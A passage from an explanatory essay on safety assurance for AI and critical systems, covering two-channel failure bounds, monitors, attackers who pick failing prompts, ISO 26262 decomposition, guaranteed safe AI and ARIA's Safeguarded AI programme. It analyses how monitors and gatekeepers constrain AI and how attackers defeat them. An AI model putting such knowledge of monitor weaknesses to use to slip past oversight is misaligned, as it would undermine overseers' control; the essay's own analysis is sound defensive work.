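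If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails with probability at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. (The 1% is an illustration, not an assessment of Sizewell's secondary system.)

To see why hard demands no longer matter, imagine 100 reactors, each with a differently built channel B, where exactly one of those channels is imperfect. In 99 reactors, B works on every demand, however hard. In the reactor with the imperfect channel, we have assumed that B fails whenever A does, so hard demands cannot make the channels any more dependent. That reactor fails on one demand in 1,000, so the average failure rate across all 100 is one in 100,000.

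This average combines two possible cases. A reactor with a perfect channel B never fails, while one with an imperfect channel B may fail on one demand in 1,000. If a company supplies copies of the same channel B to a million customers, either all the copies have the same fault or none do.

A valid proof is also not enough to establish perfection, because the whole channel, including its sensors, must be free of critical failures, even ones that the specification overlooked. Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for thoroughly verified channels. A single failure in final testing invalidates the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the channel.

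The poison classifier can't serve as channel B. Its head may be perfect, but the channel also includes the backbone, and a classifier that has already missed one poison request has pB = 1. The bound is then pA, the same as without the classifier. A program that blocks every attempt to delete a file outside one folder is a much better candidate, because engineers can plausibly claim that the entire mechanism is perfect.

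### When an attacker picks the demands

The value of pA applies to demands that arise at random, such as combinations of pressures in a reactor's pipes. People who attack chatbots instead search for prompts that work. If an attacker can find a demand on which A fails, pA is effectively 1 and the bound becomes pB. In the example, the bound rises a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01.

Even an attacker who just tries 3,000 random demands has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of finding at least one on which A fails.

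The remaining 0.01 is the probability that some attack on the system could succeed, not the share of attacks that do. If such an attack exists, the attacker can repeat it. Assessors also have to judge perfection over everything an attacker could send. A channel that handles every event a reactor can physically produce may still fail on a forged sensor reading, so pB is likely to be higher when there are attackers.

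### False alarms

Since either channel can shut the reactor down, a second channel adds a second source of needless shutdowns. These can be far more frequent than missed demands. Suppose a reactor has two genuine demands a year, but its protection software checks ten times per second whether to act. That is about 315 million checks a year, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million per check would cause about 315 needless shutdowns a year.

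Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false alarms from channel B by multiplying the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it can raise false alarms, by the rate at which it would raise them if it were. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, this product has to be very small. They suggest that engineers may need a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million, or about one in 1,000 if testing has also shown that false alarms are rare.

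A monitor that perfectly implements its specification can still raise a harmful alarm if the specification is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor checked an aircraft data system by rejecting implausible readings, including any roll faster than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, exactly as specified, treated the readings as a data system failure and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore leave how well a rule matches the danger it is meant to detect out of the claim of perfection, and say engineers should measure that match as a rate.

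### Uncertainty about both numbers

No assessor knows pA or pB exactly, and the uncertainties about them may be connected. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood what the reactor needs. If they did, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If they misunderstood, both numbers are a hundred times higher. pA then averages 0.00109 and pB averages 0.0109, and multiplying these averages gives about 0.000012. But what matters is the average of the product, which is 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the averages understates the risk more than eightfold because a misunderstanding damages both channels.

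Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They assume that such a fault always causes failure:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average values if there is no common fault. With C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a value below 0.00001 for common faults, so under that limit, improving either channel cannot bring the total below 0.00001. For a chatbot and its filter, a common fault might be a policy that leaves out a dangerous substance. A company that wrote both from the same policy would struggle to argue that C is close to 0.00001.

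Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a rule that holds however the two guesses are connected, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001, they can be at least 85% confident that pA × pB is below 0.00000001. The conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the two claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

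The result is less reassuring than it looks because it puts no limit on the failure rate in the remaining 15%. If pA and pB both equalled 1 in the same 5% of cases, the assessor's beliefs would still hold, but the average probability of failure would be about 5%.

Testing also gives little support to a claim of perfection. A channel that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may have a fault that appears once in a billion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, report that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of passed tests need not increase confidence that a channel is perfect.

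They therefore replace "perfect" with *quasi-perfect*, which means failing with a probability below some tiny number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, ε = 0.0001 gives a 99% chance that a quasi-perfect channel never fails. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term bounds the risk of joint failure if B is quasi-perfect, because the two channels can't fail together more often than B fails. The second covers the case where B is not quasi-perfect, again assuming that B fails whenever A does. With ε = 0.000001, pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the total is about 0.000011, slightly more than the original 0.00001.

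This trade is sensible for reactors, because tests can support it, but bad for systems under attack. A channel can count as quasi-perfect even if it always fails on a few inputs, as long as those inputs are rare in ordinary use, and an attacker can choose them deliberately.

### What random tests can support

A company can also test the whole system instead of arguing from its parts. If the company sees no misses in n independent random tests, it can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n (see the first section).

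Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 in this way takes about 300,000 tests. With the Littlewood-Rushby bound, 3,000 tests of channel A and a 1% doubt that channel B is perfect give a similar figure, so a credible claim of perfection can greatly reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 tests.

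If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver's intervention, the test supports, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate below three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a test would show that the rate is probably less than one per million miles, but a car with a rate of exactly one per million has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

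The tests also have to resemble real use, and whoever judges the results has to recognise failures. The 3/n bound rises to 3.75/n if a judge notices only 80% of harmful answers, and to 30/n if some kinds of request are up to ten times as common in real use as in the tests. The tests give no bound for requests they could never have included. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human behaviour may also shift, for example if drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

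### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

Carmakers have a standard way to combine parts of different quality, set out in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Parts with no safety requirement get the label QM, for ordinary quality management.

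Engineers may split a requirement between two parts and develop one or both to a lower grade. The standard calls this *decomposition* and permits the following splits.

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Each part has to satisfy the whole original requirement by itself. The parts must also be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to analyse whether a single cause, such as a fault in a shared power supply or software library, could make both fail, and whether a failure in one could spread to the other. If they can't rule these out, they can't use the lower grades. Splitting a requirement doesn't relax the limits on random hardware failures, and engineers still have to integrate and test the combined parts to the original grade.

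For a car driven by a neural network, the most natural choice is D + QM. The network gets the label QM, and a conventional monitor that can brake the car meets ASIL D. The safety argument then relies entirely on the monitor, as in the Simplex designs described earlier.

A split into B + B between two neural networks would be much harder to defend. Even if they run on separate chips with separate power supplies, both may fail to detect a pedestrian in an unusual costume because neither network's training data included one. The grades describe how carefully engineers developed each part. They aren't failure rates, so the table gives no basis for multiplying them.

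Aviation has a similar rule, although its strictest level is Level A. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines let engineers build a Level A system from a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. They offer their bound as a mathematical justification for such rules, which until then had been based largely on engineering judgement.

### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of whole systems, so a safety argument shouldn't start from the parts. Her reason is that accidents often happen when every component does what its designers specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely cause is that its landing legs unfolded correctly but with a jolt that triggered the sensors that detect the ground. The software, which met its written requirements,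 took this for a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Leveson's method therefore starts from the losses people want to prevent. Engineers work out which commands, such as shutting down the engines too early, could cause those losses, and only then decide what each part must do.

An incident on an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 supports Leveson's view. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two of the plane's four engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check rules taken from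 the whole system's safety case, such as how fuel should be distributed among the tanks, and not the requirements of individual components.

Tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete the task safely.

None of this contradicts assume-guarantee reasoning. If someone had written down the assumption that the lander's sensors signal only a real landing, a check of the legs would have shown it was false. Leveson's objection is that engineers who look at one part at a time are unlikely to think of that assumption. A safety case can answer this objection only if its writers derive the requirements for each part from the dangers to the whole system. For the chatbot, they would start with how somebody might get help with a poison, and might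 well find that the greatest danger lies outside the classifier.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to AI. The first question they pose in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) is "What is the system?" In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe even if the model misbehaves. They consider aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want regulators to assess the deployed system instead, with external monitors, barriers between parts and safe ways to fail.

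Their approach works best for mostly conventional systems, such as a self-driving car that uses AI only to recognise objects. They admit that it becomes harder when a language model does nearly everything, because people often can't specify a correct answer and checking one may require more AI. An AI checker is unlikely to be perfect in the sense used by the Littlewood-Rushby bound, so the safety case has to fall back on failure rates, which nobody can safely multiply together. External checks are still worthwhile in systems that rely this heavily on a model, but the mathematical argument for them is weakest there.

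In that paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also regarded superintelligence as remote. The advice to assess whole systems doesn't depend on that forecast. If the forecast is wrong, there is more reason to limit what a model can do when it misbehaves.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a guarantee should cover effects on the world, but they are much more optimistic about proving one. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

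- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

This extends the scheme Φ(W(S(N))) from the first section, in which a network N works inside a system S in a world W, to AI in general. The guarantee may be a certainty or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should allow for events that nobody can assign a probability to. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

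Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs apply only to a simplified model of the world. For example, engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that it would land safely. Dickson also expects any guarantee about the physical world to hold for short periods at best. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the possible threats directly.

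*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an inexact model can still support a valid guarantee. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49. Engineers can deliberately make a model too cautious, so that it allows for everything that could really happen. They can also check the model against sensor readings during operation, as ModelPlex does. If they can't guarantee safety over the long term, they can verify a short period and renew the guarantee before it runs out. Every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this approach makes them explicit.

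That is a good answer for machines. The car in the earlier section was safe on both wet and dry roads once its engineers allowed for a wide range of braking, although it had to keep a longer distance. For chatbots, the same caution may leave nothing useful. A model of readers that assumes nothing about their behavior must include the possibility that one of them will combine a dozen ordinary chemistry answers into a recipe for poison, so a verifier using that model would reject most of chemistry. To allow more, someone would have to prove limits on how people behave, and neither side of the debate has shown how.

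Writing the specification may be just as difficult. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, current methods for translating ordinary language into formal rules often produce well-formed rules with the wrong meaning, the mistake described in the section on agents.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

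The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have most of the skills the work required. Paying a separate team to train specialised AI therefore no longer seemed worthwhile. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that this was a sound decision.

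Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, names Nora Ammann as the new director. Ammann explains there that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for training AI to open-source tools that many AI agents can use to build models and proofs. ARIA also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and it now concentrates on making society more resilient.

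The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann cites the HACMS aircraft as evidence that verified components can withstand determined attackers and expects AI to reduce the cost of the proofs.

This goal is more achievable than the original one, but it is also different. A verified firewall could protect a power station from an AI-driven attack without anyone having to model the attacker's behaviour, so it would provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could make a powerful AI safe to use. The new plan also doesn't remove the problem of specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully. Someone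 who receives a proof from another organisation will also need good reason to believe that it describes the system actually in use.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but has not yet decided whether to fund another round of applications.
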